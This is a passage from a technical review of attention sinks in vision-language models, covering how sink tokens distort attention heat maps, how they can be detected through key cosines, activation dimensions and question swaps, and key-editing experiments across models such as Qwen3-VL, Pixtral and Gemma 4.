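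*SAGE* adds a second measure, which stacks the attention scores for many prompts into a matrix and computes how much of the matrix a single fixed pattern can explain. Across two models and two benchmarks, the two measures correlate strongly over the layers (between 0.89 and 0.94). This is weaker support than it looks, because both measures are computed from the same attention scores. The second measure also rises when all the scores share a large constant, even though such a constant doesn't change the softmax output.

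Both measures are lowest at layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5, counting from zero. In the version with 32 layers, that is about three quarters of the way up. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-VL-8B with 150 images, comparing the eight most-attended tokens under the real question and under an unrelated prompt. The overlap was lowest at layers 18 to 21 of 36, just past the halfway point. Three quarters of the way up Qwen3-VL-8B, the sinks have already taken over. The common advice to use "the middle layers" is therefore too vague to follow, and it is better to repeat the overlap test on the model in question, which requires only a second prompt and no marked targets. (A low overlap shows that the map changes with the question. It doesn't show that the map changes in the right way.)

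Even the most responsive layers can contain sinks. Zhang and colleagues averaged the attention maps of layers 18 and 21 to choose where to zoom in on an image, using a window one third as wide and one third as high as the grid. With the raw map of Qwen3-VL-8B, the window contained the centre of a target in only 22% of the cases where the method zoomed in. With the raw map from similar depths in InternVL3-8B, which has almost no visual sinks, it did so in 91% of cases.

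*SAGE* also tested whether attention at a given layer can affect the answer. At one layer, it added 5 to the attention scores of image tokens in a region chosen by a separate vision model and subtracted 2 from the scores of the other image tokens. This multiplies the region's attention relative to the rest of the image by $e^7$, or about 1,100. With this change at layer 24, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 54.6% of questions correctly on TextVQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, up from 44.0%. A random region of the same size gave 43.1%.

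When attention was redirected in two layers at once, accuracy on TextVQA averaged 19.2% for pairs of the earliest layers, 62.0% for pairs of middle layers and 62.4% for pairs of final layers. Redirecting attention helped as much in the final layers as in the middle ones, which was less expected because the final layers barely respond to the prompt without intervention. So a map that stays the same for every question is not evidence that the image has stopped mattering at that depth. The gain at layer 24 also doesn't make that layer's original map faithful, because the useful information about where to look came from outside the model.

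### The disputed last layer

Researchers describe the final layers differently. Zhang and colleagues find that visual sinks collapse in the last layer of every model they tested except Pixtral-12B, where a fixed token still receives a third of the attention to the image. *SAGE* describes attention in the final layers as concentrating on the same few regions whatever the prompt.

Kan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAR*, report that intermediate layers often outperform the final ones, and attribute this to what they call re-sinking. They argue that training relies mostly on text, so attention to the image gets little training signal and attention heads turn into sink heads, which attend to background with little meaning. Their method, which keeps heads focused on relevant regions and thins out the sink heads, improved results on 20 benchmarks.

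The conflict between Zhang and colleagues and *SAGE* may come partly from how they measured attention. Every layer has a top 5% of image tokens, even one that spreads its attention almost evenly, so a mild but fixed preference for certain positions is enough to keep the overlap high. Zhang and colleagues found such a preference in late layers, where the most-attended token still fell on the outer edge of the image several times more often than chance after they removed the sinks. A last layer could therefore have no sinks by their definition and still look insensitive to the prompt in *SAGE*. The two papers also measured different models. The overlap figures in *SAGE* come from the older LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL.

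A collapse in the last layer would fit what Sun and colleagues saw in the text model Qwen3-8B, which cancels its massive activation in its last two layers, but nobody in these studies traced the collapse to that cancellation. Kan and colleagues' results don't settle the question, because an intermediate layer can give better answers for reasons other than sinks.

Whichever account is right, the last layer is a bad default for an attention map, since removing its sinks would not make its attention depend on the question. Researchers should also check sudden changes in late layers, such as the much-discussed spike at layer 31 of Qwen2.5-Omni, for sinks before interpreting them as a stage of processing.

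### A few heads that locate objects

Heads in the same layer can behave very differently. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs a Few Attention Heads for Visual Grounding*, a second paper by Kang and colleagues (2025), claims that a few heads are enough for visual grounding, which means finding the region of an image that a phrase refers to. If so, an average over all heads mixes the maps from those few heads with a much larger number of others.

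Zhang and colleagues checked whether the heads that locate the target also attend to sinks. At the sink layer of every model with substantial visual sinks, heads that gave more of their image attention to sinks gave less to the target. The target is so small that a head could attend strongly to both, even though its weights have to sum to one. A head with 80% of its image attention on sinks could put the other 20% on the target, which would then have about 50 times the uniform share. The target actually gets about a tenth of the uniform share in such heads, compared with 10 to 30 times the uniform share in heads with less than half of their image attention on sinks.

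Averaging across heads can hide the few that locate the target. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4 of a layer's 32 heads each give the target 20% of their attention, and the other 28 each give one sink 30%. On the average map, the target has 4 × 20 / 32 = 2.5% and the sink has 28 × 30 / 32 = 26%, so the sink is about ten times brighter. Averaging dilutes whatever differs between maps, so almost any average favours a sink, which is by definition what the maps have in common.

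Selecting the heads with the most attention to the image can make the problem worse, because a head with 80% of its attention on one image sink would rank highest. Kang and colleagues avoid this by ranking heads on their attention to image tokens other than sinks, and they call the high-scoring heads image-centric.

Choosing heads by how well they match the right answer can select heads that match only by chance. A model with 36 layers of 32 heads has 1,152 heads. If each head's most-attended token were random and the target covered 0.3% of the image, about 3.5 heads would land on the target on average, and the chance that at least one did would be 97%. Someone who looks through all the heads and prints the best match will therefore nearly always find a convincing map. Heads should be chosen on one set of images and used on another. The same applies to layers. For Gemma 4, Zhang and colleagues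 picked the pair of layers that found the target most often on 60 V\* images, and they acknowledge that their V\* results for that family are therefore not fully independent.

Heads with sinks can also be useful. Zhang, Quan and colleagues, in *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, found dense sinks among the image tokens in early layers and sparse ones in deep layers. In their experiments, the heads with dense sinks helped reduce hallucination. Leaving a head out of a map may make the map clearer, but that head may still have affected the answer.

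### Which text token to plot

A map also depends on the text token whose attention it shows. With left-to-right attention, a token receives no information from later tokens. In "What is the colour of the clock?", the words before "clock" therefore carry no information about which object the user means, unless something earlier in the conversation mentions it. An average over the question still includes their attention. The last token of the prompt comes after the whole question, but the model also uses it to predict the first word of the answer, which may be only "The".

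Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, measured how attention changes during an answer. They gave four models a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and asked them to reply with "The fruit in the image is", then the fruit's name, then the answer to the puzzle. Attention to the image peaked when the models named the fruit and was low when they produced the number. When the instructions reversed the order of the tasks, the peaks changed places.

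They then used attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen tokens to measure how the output changes. Without blocking, LLaVA-OneVision-7B named the fruit correctly in 64.9% of cases. Blocking attention to the image while the model produced the name reduced this to 15.0%. When attention to the image was blocked during the introductory words, which include "image" and "fruit", accuracy was 70.9%. An attention map for the word "fruit" in that reply would therefore show attention that the model didn't need to name the fruit.

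The attention map for a generated word could be taken from either of two steps. To produce "strawberry", the model computes attention from the position of the word before it, "is". At the next step, "strawberry" is the input, and the model uses its position to predict what follows. Gupta and colleagues found high attention to the image at both steps. The map from the first step is the one relevant to why the model chose "strawberry", but software that labels each row of attention with its input token will label that row "is".

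According to *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026), attention to the image scatters and drifts away from the relevant regions during multi-step reasoning. A map taken at the final answer may therefore be diffuse even if an earlier step depended on one small part of the image.

Changing the text token has little effect on sinks in late layers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the V\* question with a generic prompt, the late-layer sinks before and after the change had an overlap between 0.73 and 0.92.

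### Combining layers by attention rollout

Attention rollout is a method for including the indirect routes that a map from one layer misses. It multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers:

$$R = \tilde A^{(L)}\,\tilde A^{(L-1)} \cdots \tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(\ell)} + I\right).$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}$ contains the attention weights of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, with one row for each attending token. The identity matrix $I$ stands for what each token keeps of its own hidden state, and the factor of one half assumes that a token keeps as much as it takes in. The row of $R$ for the last token adds up all routes from the input tokens to it, each weighted by the product of the weights along the way. (*SAGE* applies rollout to a separate vision Transformer, to pick out the regions to which it directs attention.)

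Multiplying attention matrices across layers concentrates weight on sinks. Suppose every other token gives the first token of the text 60% of its attention at every layer. After the factor of one half, 30% of the remaining weight moves to the first token at each step and stays there, because the first token can attend only to itself. After ten layers, all the other tokens together have $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, of the weight.

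Leaving out the text sink doesn't solve the problem, because visual sinks in late layers gain as well. In another invented case, text tokens give the target 10% of their attention in each of four middle layers, and then give an image sink 10% in each of the 18 layers above. The rest of their attention goes to other text tokens, and the image tokens attend only to themselves. Rollout starts from the top of the stack, and each late layer moves 5% of the remaining weight to the sink. The two tokens end up with

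$$\text{sink: } 1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 60\%, \qquad \text{target: } 0.95^{18}\,(1 - 0.95^{4}) \approx 7\%.$$

The sink appears about eight times as strong as the target, although each received 10% of the attention in the layers where it mattered. A plain average over the 22 layers would make it 4.5 times as strong. In a real model, an image sink can also attend to earlier tokens, so some of its weight would pass to them, much of it to the text sink.

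Rollout accounts for indirect routes, but it makes the problem of sinks worse. Like a map from one layer, it ignores the value vectors, so routes through a sink that passes on almost nothing can dominate the result.

### Adding up attention by type of input

Many analyses sum the attention weights over a whole image, video or recording to see which one the model relied on. In an invented example, a model is given video and audio of a dog barking. At the last token, the video receives 30% of the attention, the audio 4% and the text 66%. Four video tokens account for 27 of the video's 30 percentage points, and they receive the same attention for every question, so the video's larger share is weak evidence that the model relied on it more than on the audio.

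| | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 30% | 4% |
| Without the four sink tokens | 3% | 4% |

Setting the sinks aside reverses the ranking, but the new ranking is fragile. If one of the four tokens held 2 points and turned out not to be a sink, the video would lead again with 5%. The new ranking also depends on the assumption that the sinks carry no information, which needs a separate test. The same rule for finding sinks has to apply to the audio tokens, since some of their 4% may belong to sinks too.

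Sums and per-token averages can disagree even before anyone removes a sink. For example, if 1,000 video tokens get an average of 0.03% of the attention each and 100 audio tokens get an average of 0.04% each, the video gets more attention in total (30% against 4%) but less per token. The sum favours the type of input with more tokens, while the average can make a short recording look important. Neither is the correct measure of reliance, so a claim that holds under only one of them is weak.

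Gupta and colleagues average attention over all layers and heads and sum it over all image tokens. *SAGE* warns that averaging over layers hides the differences between them. The all-layer average was adequate for Gupta and colleagues because they asked when the model attends to the image, not where in the image it attends.

To deal with tokens that always receive a lot of attention, they subtract each part's mean over all steps and samples:

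$$\hat\alpha_t(c) = \alpha_t(c) - \bar\alpha(c),$$

where $\alpha_t(c)$ is the attention to part $c$ of the input at step $t$. In one of their examples the first token receives about 30% of the attention throughout, and the subtraction brings it close to zero. They take this as a sign that the token has little effect. The subtraction can't show that, because it would also remove an input that the model used equally at every step. Their knockout test is better evidence: with the first token blocked throughout, LLaVA-OneVision-7B named the fruit correctly in 71.1% of cases, more than before. Xiao and colleagues saw a model break down without its first tokens, but they dropped them before the softmax, which redistributed the attention. Gupta and colleagues define blocking as setting weights to zero after the softmax, which may explain the difference.

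### Scaling the heat map

Plotting software usually divides every weight by the largest one, so that the brightest token has the value 1. At layer 30 of Qwen3-VL-8B, visual sinks reach 1,259 times the uniform share, according to Zhang and colleagues, while target tokens typically have 10 to 100 times. A target token with 50 times the uniform share then appears at 4% of full brightness, and an ordinary token at 0.08%. On most colour scales both look like background, so the viewer sees only one or two bright dots. Enlarging and smoothing the map to fit the photograph then spreads each dot into a blob that can look like an object.

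On a logarithmic scale from the uniform share to the maximum, the same target token appears at $\ln 50/\ln 1{,}259$, or 55% of full brightness. This makes it visible, but it also brightens tokens with only a few times the uniform share. Another option is to cap the scale, for example at the 99th percentile. With about 3,300 image tokens, this gives the 33 strongest tokens full brightness, so sinks no longer hide the target but look just as important.

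Scaling each map to its own maximum also makes maps impossible to compare. The brightest token gets the value 1 whether a layer spreads its attention almost evenly or puts 40% of it on a single sink. Printing the unscaled maximum next to each map, as a multiple of the uniform share, lets a viewer tell the two cases apart.

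## Finding the sink tokens in a map

Brightness alone doesn't show whether a token on an attention map is a visual sink or part of what the question is about. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart using attention weights, hidden states, keys or values. These methods agree well on some models but poorly on others, so it matters which one a published map relies on.

### A threshold on the attention itself

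The simplest detector is the rule that Zhang and colleagues used to count visual sinks. Besides lying outside the box around the target object, a token with a share $r_j$ of the attention to $n$ image tokens must satisfy

$$n\,r_j \ge 100 .$$

A V\* photograph becomes about 3,300 image tokens in Qwen3-VL, so the uniform share is 0.03% and the threshold is 3%. A token that receives 25% of the attention to the image has 0.25 × 3,300 = 825 times the uniform share, far above the threshold.

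The same rule is much stricter for a small image. Qwen3-VL turns a photograph from the high-resolution benchmark HR-Bench into 12,400 tokens, and a token then needs only 0.8% of the attention to qualify. In one test, Zhang and colleagues reduced Gemma 4's images to 261 tokens. At that size a token needs 38%, so an image can have at most two sinks. No token can qualify in an image with fewer than 100 tokens. Sink counts at different resolutions are therefore not comparable.

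The threshold of 100 times the uniform share is also somewhat arbitrary. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens per image reach it. Another three or so have the same kind of key as those four but receive only 10 to 100 times the uniform share, and Zhang and colleagues regard them as sinks too. Lowering the threshold to 10 would include them, but target tokens often fall in that range as well.

The rule needs the box to separate sinks from the target. In the upper half of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers, only 5% of the tokens above the threshold lie on the target, compared with 85% in InternVL3-8B, which has almost no visual sinks. Without the box, the same rule would find mostly sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B and mostly the target in InternVL3-8B. But someone who already has a box around the relevant object needs the map much less. Lying outside the box is also weak evidence that a token is a sink, since a street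 sign next to the target might help to answer the question. The rule doesn't test whether the attention depends on the question, which is what distinguishes a sink.

### The text sink's dimensions in image tokens

Kang and colleagues compared the hidden states of high-attention image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B that were related to the word in question with those of high-attention image tokens that were not. Only the unrelated tokens had massive activations, and these were in the same dimensions as those of the marker that begins the text, which is the model's text sink.

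These dimensions come from the base language model. Llama 2 has its massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and its descendant LLaVA-1.5-7B still has them in the same dimensions after training on images. Kang and colleagues found the same match in other models, and use dimensions 2100 and 4743 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 458 and 2570 for Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 3584 for InternVL2-8B.

Their detector, the sink-dimension value, is the largest activation in those dimensions, divided by the root mean square of the whole hidden state:

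$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d'=1}^{D} x[d']^2}} .$$

Here $x$ is the token's hidden state as it enters the layer, $D$ is its number of dimensions, and $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of known sink dimensions. A token counts as a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20. With 4,096 dimensions, the largest possible score is 64, and a score of 20 means one dimension accounts for about 10% of the vector's squared length.

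When Kang and colleagues plotted this score against attention, the image tokens with high attention fell into two clearly separate groups, one with low scores and one with high. The score also flags some tokens that receive little attention. Kang and colleagues keep these because, they argue, a token with little attention contributes little. Keeping them is harmless when cleaning up a map, but it inflates any count of sinks.

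The score doesn't use the question, so in a model that reads the image first, one pass over the image is enough to compute it.

### The same score on video

In models that take video, the method can label too many tokens as sinks. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in MLLMs*, found that it labelled most tokens in the deeper layers of Qwen2.5-Omni as sinks. When the question was whether a helicopter was visible, the flagged tokens included the ones that showed the helicopter. Those tokens also received high attention, so adding a high-attention requirement would not have prevented the error. In video-SALMONN2+, another model for video with sound, nearly all of the 11,140 tokens passed the threshold in the final layers.

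Raising the threshold helps much more in one size of the same model than in another. The table shows the average share of input tokens that the score flags, as a range across four benchmarks.

| Threshold | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0–15.3% | 24.5–33.3% |
| 25 | 1.3–2.5% | 11.4–16.4% |
| 30 | 0.03–0.13% | 6.0–8.3% |

Yoo and colleagues trace the problem to the sink dimensions. In Qwen2.5-Omni, 87% of tokens have unusually large values (above 6) in dimension 458, and 90% do in dimension 2570. The formula makes this worse because it divides a token's value only by that token's own root mean square. A token with a value of 20,000 and a root mean square of 400 gets the same score, 50, as one with a value of 200 and a root mean square of 4.

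They prefer an older criterion, from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, which compares each token with the rest of the layer:

$$\max_{d} |x_i[d]| \;>\; \max\bigl(100,\; 1000 \times \text{median}\,|z|\bigr),$$

where the median is over all values $z$ in the hidden states of all tokens. In Qwen2.5-Omni this usually selects one token per layer, and always a token that belongs to the fixed structure of the prompt.

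To compare the criteria, Yoo and colleagues switched off the sink dimensions in selected tokens and ran AVHBench, a set of questions on which models tend to infer sounds from the picture or objects from the sound. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to zero when they did this to the one token chosen by the older criterion, but only to 71.1% when they did it to all the other tokens flagged by the sink-dimension value. This shows that the model can't function without its text sink, as Xiao and colleagues had already found. It is much weaker evidence about whether the other tokens are sinks, because a visual sink could well be dispensable too.

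A second test gives stronger evidence against using the sink-dimension value to find the text sink. Yoo and colleagues have a method that turns the outputs of attention heads towards the sink's value vector. Without the method, the 3B model's accuracy on the DailyOmni benchmark was 55.0%. With it, accuracy was 55.8% when the sink was chosen by the older criterion, but 44.0% when the sink was chosen as the token with the highest sink-dimension value. So even the highest-scoring token is not reliably the text sink in this model.

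The older criterion is a poor replacement for reading an attention map, though. It is selective because its threshold is so high that usually only the text sink exceeds it, and the text sink isn't on the map of the image or video. The experiments also don't separate the effect of video from that of the model. Qwen2-VL-7B has the same two sink dimensions, and Kang and colleagues used the threshold of 20 on it without reporting so many sink tokens.

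### The lengths of hidden states, keys and values

The text sink has a very long hidden state but a short key and value. If visual sinks form in the same way, the lengths of these vectors should reveal them. To find them, one can compute the Euclidean length of one of the three vectors for each image token and rank the tokens, with long hidden states, short keys or short values at the top. There is no standard threshold, but in the full-attention models with substantial visual sinks, Zhang and colleagues found that a sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as the median for the image, which leaves a wide range for setting a cut-off.

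Gemma 4's visual sinks do not show these signs. Their hidden states are within a factor of two of the median length at every depth, and their values are of ordinary size. Pixtral-12B has a milder version of the problem. Its one fixed sink has a massive activation, but some tokens at the image border have even longer hidden states and receive less attention.

Massive activations affect both the length of the hidden state and the sink-dimension value, but the length sums over all dimensions, whereas Kang and colleagues calculate the sink-dimension value from only one or two and divide by the token's own size. Zhang and colleagues tested the length, so their results are only indirect evidence about Kang and colleagues' method.

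### The direction of the key

Zhang and colleagues instead compare the direction of each image token's key with that of the text sink's key, which most queries match. Their measure is the centred key cosine,

$$\tilde c_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar k)\cdot(k_{t^*} - \bar k)}{\lVert k_j - \bar k\rVert\;\lVert k_{t^*} - \bar k\rVert},$$

where $k_j$ is the key of image token $j$, $k_{t^*}$ is the key of the text sink, and $\bar k$ is the average key of all the image tokens. They compute it for each set of keys in a layer and average the results.

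Subtracting the average matters because the image keys may all point partly in the same direction. In two dimensions, for example, let the average image key be (0, 4) and the text sink's key be (3, 4). Before subtraction, the text sink's key has a cosine of 0.80 with an ordinary token's key of (0, 5) and 0.98 with a visual sink's key of (2, 4). After subtraction, the three keys are (3, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0), and the cosines are 0 and 1.

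The calculation requires knowing which token is the text sink. It isn't always the first one, so using the first token's key may mean measuring the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues choose the text token that receives the most attention from the question in the middle layer (in Gemma 4, the middle full-attention layer). This token is a line break in the system prompt in InternVL3-8B and a turn-opening marker near the start in Gemma 4.

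The method flags image tokens with a cosine above 0.5. In the full-attention models with substantial sinks, the median cosine is between 0.95 and 1.00 for sinks and close to zero for other image tokens, so the exact threshold makes little difference as long as it isn't too low. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a threshold of 0.5 flags about seven tokens per image, 0.4 flags 17 and 0.3 flags 84. The method skips a layer if more than 2% of its image tokens pass, because the alignment is then a property of the whole image. In Pixtral-12B, about ten tokens pass at 0.5, and the threshold must be above 0.8 to isolate its single sink.

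The method misses some tokens that behave like sinks. In the first quarter of Gemma 4's layers, the visual sinks have cosines below 0.4. The lone bright token at layer 7 of InternVL3.5-2B has a cosine of −0.03, although it takes the same share of attention on every dataset. Zhang and colleagues define a visual sink as a token whose key aligns with the text sink's, which seems too narrow given these exceptions. Their claim that alignment can make a token a sink has better support, because they produced and removed sinks by editing keys.

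### How the measures compare

Zhang and colleagues tested how well each measure ranked sinks above other image tokens, using the rule of 100 times the uniform share to label the sinks. They tested seven models, each at the layer where visual sinks receive the most attention. Besides the measures already described, they included the cosine without centring and the spread of a token's attention scores across the words of the question, which they expected to be small for sinks.

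They report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen sink scores higher than a randomly chosen other token. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. A figure far below 50% means the measure ranks tokens in the wrong order. The AUC of the centred key cosine was at least 99.0% in every model. The lowest AUC in any model was 25.0% for the length of the hidden state and 8.0% for a short value. In the model where a short value scored 8.0%, the sinks had longer values than other tokens in 92% of such pairs.

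AUC measures the quality of the whole ranking, so Zhang and colleagues also report precision. For an image with $k$ sinks, precision is the fraction of the $k$ top-scoring tokens that are sinks. The table separates the four full-attention models from the three sizes of Gemma 4.

| Sign of a sink | Lowest AUC, full attention | Precision, full attention | Lowest AUC, Gemma 4 | Precision, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
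| High centred key cosine | 100% | 95–100% | 99% | 7–61% |
| High plain key cosine | 100% | 95–100% | 94% | 0–61% |
| Short value | 100% | 95–100% | 8% | 0% |
| Long hidden state | 99% | 0–99% | 25% | 0% |
| Short key | 72% | 1–100% | 49% | 0–18% |
| Small spread of scores | 69% | 0–100% | 65% | 0–2% |

The centred key cosine performs best overall because of Gemma 4. In the full-attention models, the length of the value does just as well and is simpler to compute. The length of the hidden state can fail even in these models. In Pixtral-12B, its AUC rounds to 100%, but its precision is zero because border tokens outrank the sink.

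A measure can have a high AUC and low precision because sinks are rare. The smallest Gemma 4 model has about 1,080 image tokens and between two and three sinks per image. With an AUC of 99%, about 1% of the other tokens, or 11 tokens, still rank above an average sink. If those 11 take the top places, none of the top three is a sink. Zhang and colleagues report that this happens in Gemma 4 because other tokens have keys even closer to that of its weak text sink, so they outrank the sinks. The measure can narrow 1,080 candidates to a few dozen, but it can't reliably identify which three to discount.

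All these figures measure agreement with the attention rule, so the three extra tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B count as mistakes even though Zhang and colleagues consider them sinks. A different definition of a sink would change the results, especially the precision.

### Changing the question

A more direct test is to keep the image, change the question, and see which tokens stay bright, as a sink should.

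Suppose a photograph of a street shows a clock and a shop sign. Two maps from the same layer, one for a question about the time and one for a question about the shop's name, might share three isolated bright tokens and differ everywhere else. The three shared tokens are probably sinks, while a token that is bright only in the first map is not. This comparison doesn't require anyone to draw boxes around the clock or the sign.

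Zhang and colleagues found an overlap of 0.73 to 0.92 after such a swap, which is high for sets this small. If an image has four sinks and one drops below the threshold, the overlap is 3/4, or 0.75. If another token takes its place, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.60. They used the swap to check sinks they had already found and didn't measure how well it detects sinks, so its error rate as a detector is unknown.

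Two questions about the clock will both make the clock bright, so it could be mistaken for a sink. A request to describe the picture may also make it bright, and a face or a large caption might draw attention under almost any question without being a sink. Asking several questions about different parts of the image, and one about something it doesn't contain, reduces this risk. The swap should also be done in a layer where attention changes with the question. Otherwise, a fixed preference for certain positions will look like a set of sinks. If the question comes before the image, the keys of the image tokens can change with it, and the test becomes harder to interpret.

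Comparing words within a single prompt or reply, as Kang and colleagues did with "knife" and "cup", takes less compute because it needs no second run. The spread of each image token's attention scores across the question can put a number on this comparison, but it separated the sinks well only in Pixtral-12B. One likely reason is that a sink's score can vary a lot from word to word and still be higher than every other image token's for each word.

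### When only part of the model is accessible

With an open model and enough memory, the best procedure is to shortlist tokens by the centred key cosine, keep those that also receive many times the uniform share of attention, and confirm them by changing the question. In a model with sliding-window layers, such as Gemma 4, the result of changing the question should be given more weight than the cosine.

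Attention weights are sometimes unavailable because optimised software such as FlashAttention computes the result of attention without storing the full table of weights. Long videos are often impractical without such software. On Qwen2.5-Omni, Yoo and colleagues measured 0.98 seconds per token and 11.5 GiB of memory with FlashAttention, compared with 2.00 seconds and 17.9 GiB with ordinary code that exposes the weights. The keys, values and hidden states still exist, so the criterion that Yoo and colleagues prefer can locate the text sink, and the sink's key gives the direction for the centred cosine. If only hidden states are available, the sink-dimension value can still be used. It is wise to count the tokens it flags before relying on it, because a threshold that flags more than a few per cent of the image or video tokens is wrong for that model.

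With only attention weights, one can look for sink tokens by applying the threshold on the uniform share or by changing the question. Zhang and colleagues had no target boxes for HR-Bench and used the threshold alone, but this is safe only in a model already known to have strong visual sinks. In other models, changing the question has to substitute for the target boxes.

A reader of a published paper may have only the printed heat maps. Maps of the same image for several words or questions can still reveal sinks as isolated spots that stay in the same place. A single map isn't enough to identify a sink, even if it has a bright dot in the corner. Users of a commercial service that returns only text can't inspect its attention weights, and they can't rely on a map from another model, because models differ in whether they have visual sinks and in which layers.

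## Which models have visual sinks and where the sinks come from

In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four visual sinks receive 66% of the attention to the image at the layer where they are strongest. The figure for InternVL3-8B is 2%. The language model seems to account for much of this difference. But the visual encoder also has sinks, and researchers disagree about what happens to them once the image tokens enter the language model.

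### Ten models compared

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the attention to the image goes to visual sinks at the sink layer in each of their ten models, first on V\* and again on 50 photographs from the 4K version of HR-Bench.

| Model | Language model | Sinks per image, V\* | Share of image attention, V\* | Share of image attention, HR-Bench 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66% | 69% |
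| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 73% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 12% | 17% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24% | 41% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 8% | 10% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2% | 7% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma 4 | 4.4 | 63% | 62% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma 4 | 2.7 | 66% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma 4 | 2.6 | 81% | 83% |

A model counts as sink-bearing if its share on V\* is above 15%, and seven of the ten models do. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and Qwen3-VL-2B is below it on V\* but above it on HR-Bench. The HR-Bench figure for InternVL3-8B is probably too high, because without target boxes the count can include tokens on the target.

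The number of sinks affects how a map looks. In Pixtral-12B, one token receives three quarters of the image attention, so the map shows one dot and is otherwise almost empty. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a similar share is spread over about five tokens, and a viewer could mistake the resulting dots for a meaningful pattern.

Zhang and colleagues say that smaller models in a family have weaker sinks. This is true of the two 2B models, but Qwen3-VL-4B has a larger share than Qwen3-VL-8B, and the smallest Gemma 4 has the largest share of all. Size therefore does not reliably predict how strong the sinks will be in a model that hasn't been measured.

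### The same encoder with a different language model

InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same visual encoder and divide an image into the same number of tokens, but the first uses Qwen2.5 as its language model and the second uses Qwen3. Their visual sink shares are 2% and 24%, respectively. The shared encoder alone should not produce such a difference, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language model largely determines whether a multimodal model has visual sinks.

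This is only one pair of models, and they differ in more than the language model. InternVL3.5-8B was trained differently, and Zhang and colleagues ran it with a system prompt that switches on step-by-step reasoning. They note that all their measurements depend on the prompt.

Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both use a 36-layer Qwen3 language model, but they have different encoders and were trained differently on images. Their shares are 66% and 24%, respectively. So the language model may determine whether strong visual sinks can form, while other parts of the system affect how strong they become.

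A strong text sink is not enough to produce visual sinks. The text sink receives a similar share of the question's attention in InternVL3-8B (62%) and InternVL3.5-8B (65%). Models with an older Qwen language model may have visual sinks, since Kang and colleagues found them in Qwen2-VL-7B, although with a different criterion.

### Making and removing sinks by editing keys

In most models with visual sinks, the sinks' keys point in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this direction causes the attention to the sinks by editing keys at one layer in each of four models, using 20 V\* images.

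Let $\hat u$ be the text sink's key scaled to length one. In the removal test, they took every image token whose key had a plain cosine above 0.5 with $\hat u$, and subtracted the part of the key that lies along it:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - (k_j\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u .$$

As a control, they subtracted a random direction instead. In the writing test, they gave the text sink's key to each of eight randomly chosen image tokens. The control was a random key of the same length. All figures in the table are shares of the attention to the image.

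| Model | Sinks, unedited | Text-sink direction removed | Random direction removed | Eight tokens with the text sink's key | Eight tokens with a random key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 0% | 66% | 97% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 0% | 74% | 95% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36% | 0% | 35% | 96% | 9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 49% | 25% | 49% | 91% | 64% |
| Pixtral-12B, adjusted | 49% | 0% | 49% | 91% | 1% |

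Pixtral-12B needed an adjustment because its image keys as a whole point away from the text sink's key. If, for illustration, ordinary image keys had a component of −6 along $\hat u$ and the sink had +6, setting the sink's component to zero would still leave it 6 above the others, and the softmax responds to differences. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by setting the component to zero in random ordinary tokens, which raised those tokens' share of attention from 0% to 56%. When they instead moved the sink's component to the median of the image keys, the sink's share fell to zero.

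The writing test is less impressive than its numbers make it look, because the eight tokens could be expected to take nearly all the image attention. A token with the text sink's key must get about the same score as the text sink, which is by far the most attended token in these models. The control is useful mainly because it rules out the length of the key as the cause of this result.

The removal test is more informative, though its control, subtracting a random direction, is weak. In 128 dimensions, a random direction accounts for less than 1% of a key's squared length on average, so subtracting it barely changes the key, whereas subtracting $\hat u$ removes most of a sink's key. Still, neither test changes the tokens' hidden states or values, so the attention must depend on the key and nothing else about the token.

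These results cover four models with full attention and don't extend to every token that behaves like a sink. One exception is the lone token at layer 7 of InternVL3.5-2B, whose key has no resemblance to the text sink's. Text models have similar exceptions. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues describe tokens that become sinks but differ fundamentally from the sink at the start of the text.

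Editing the keys also doesn't explain how an image token came to have such a key. The token's hidden state passed through the visual encoder, a projector and earlier layers before it produced that key, and any of these could have contributed.

### High-norm patches and registers

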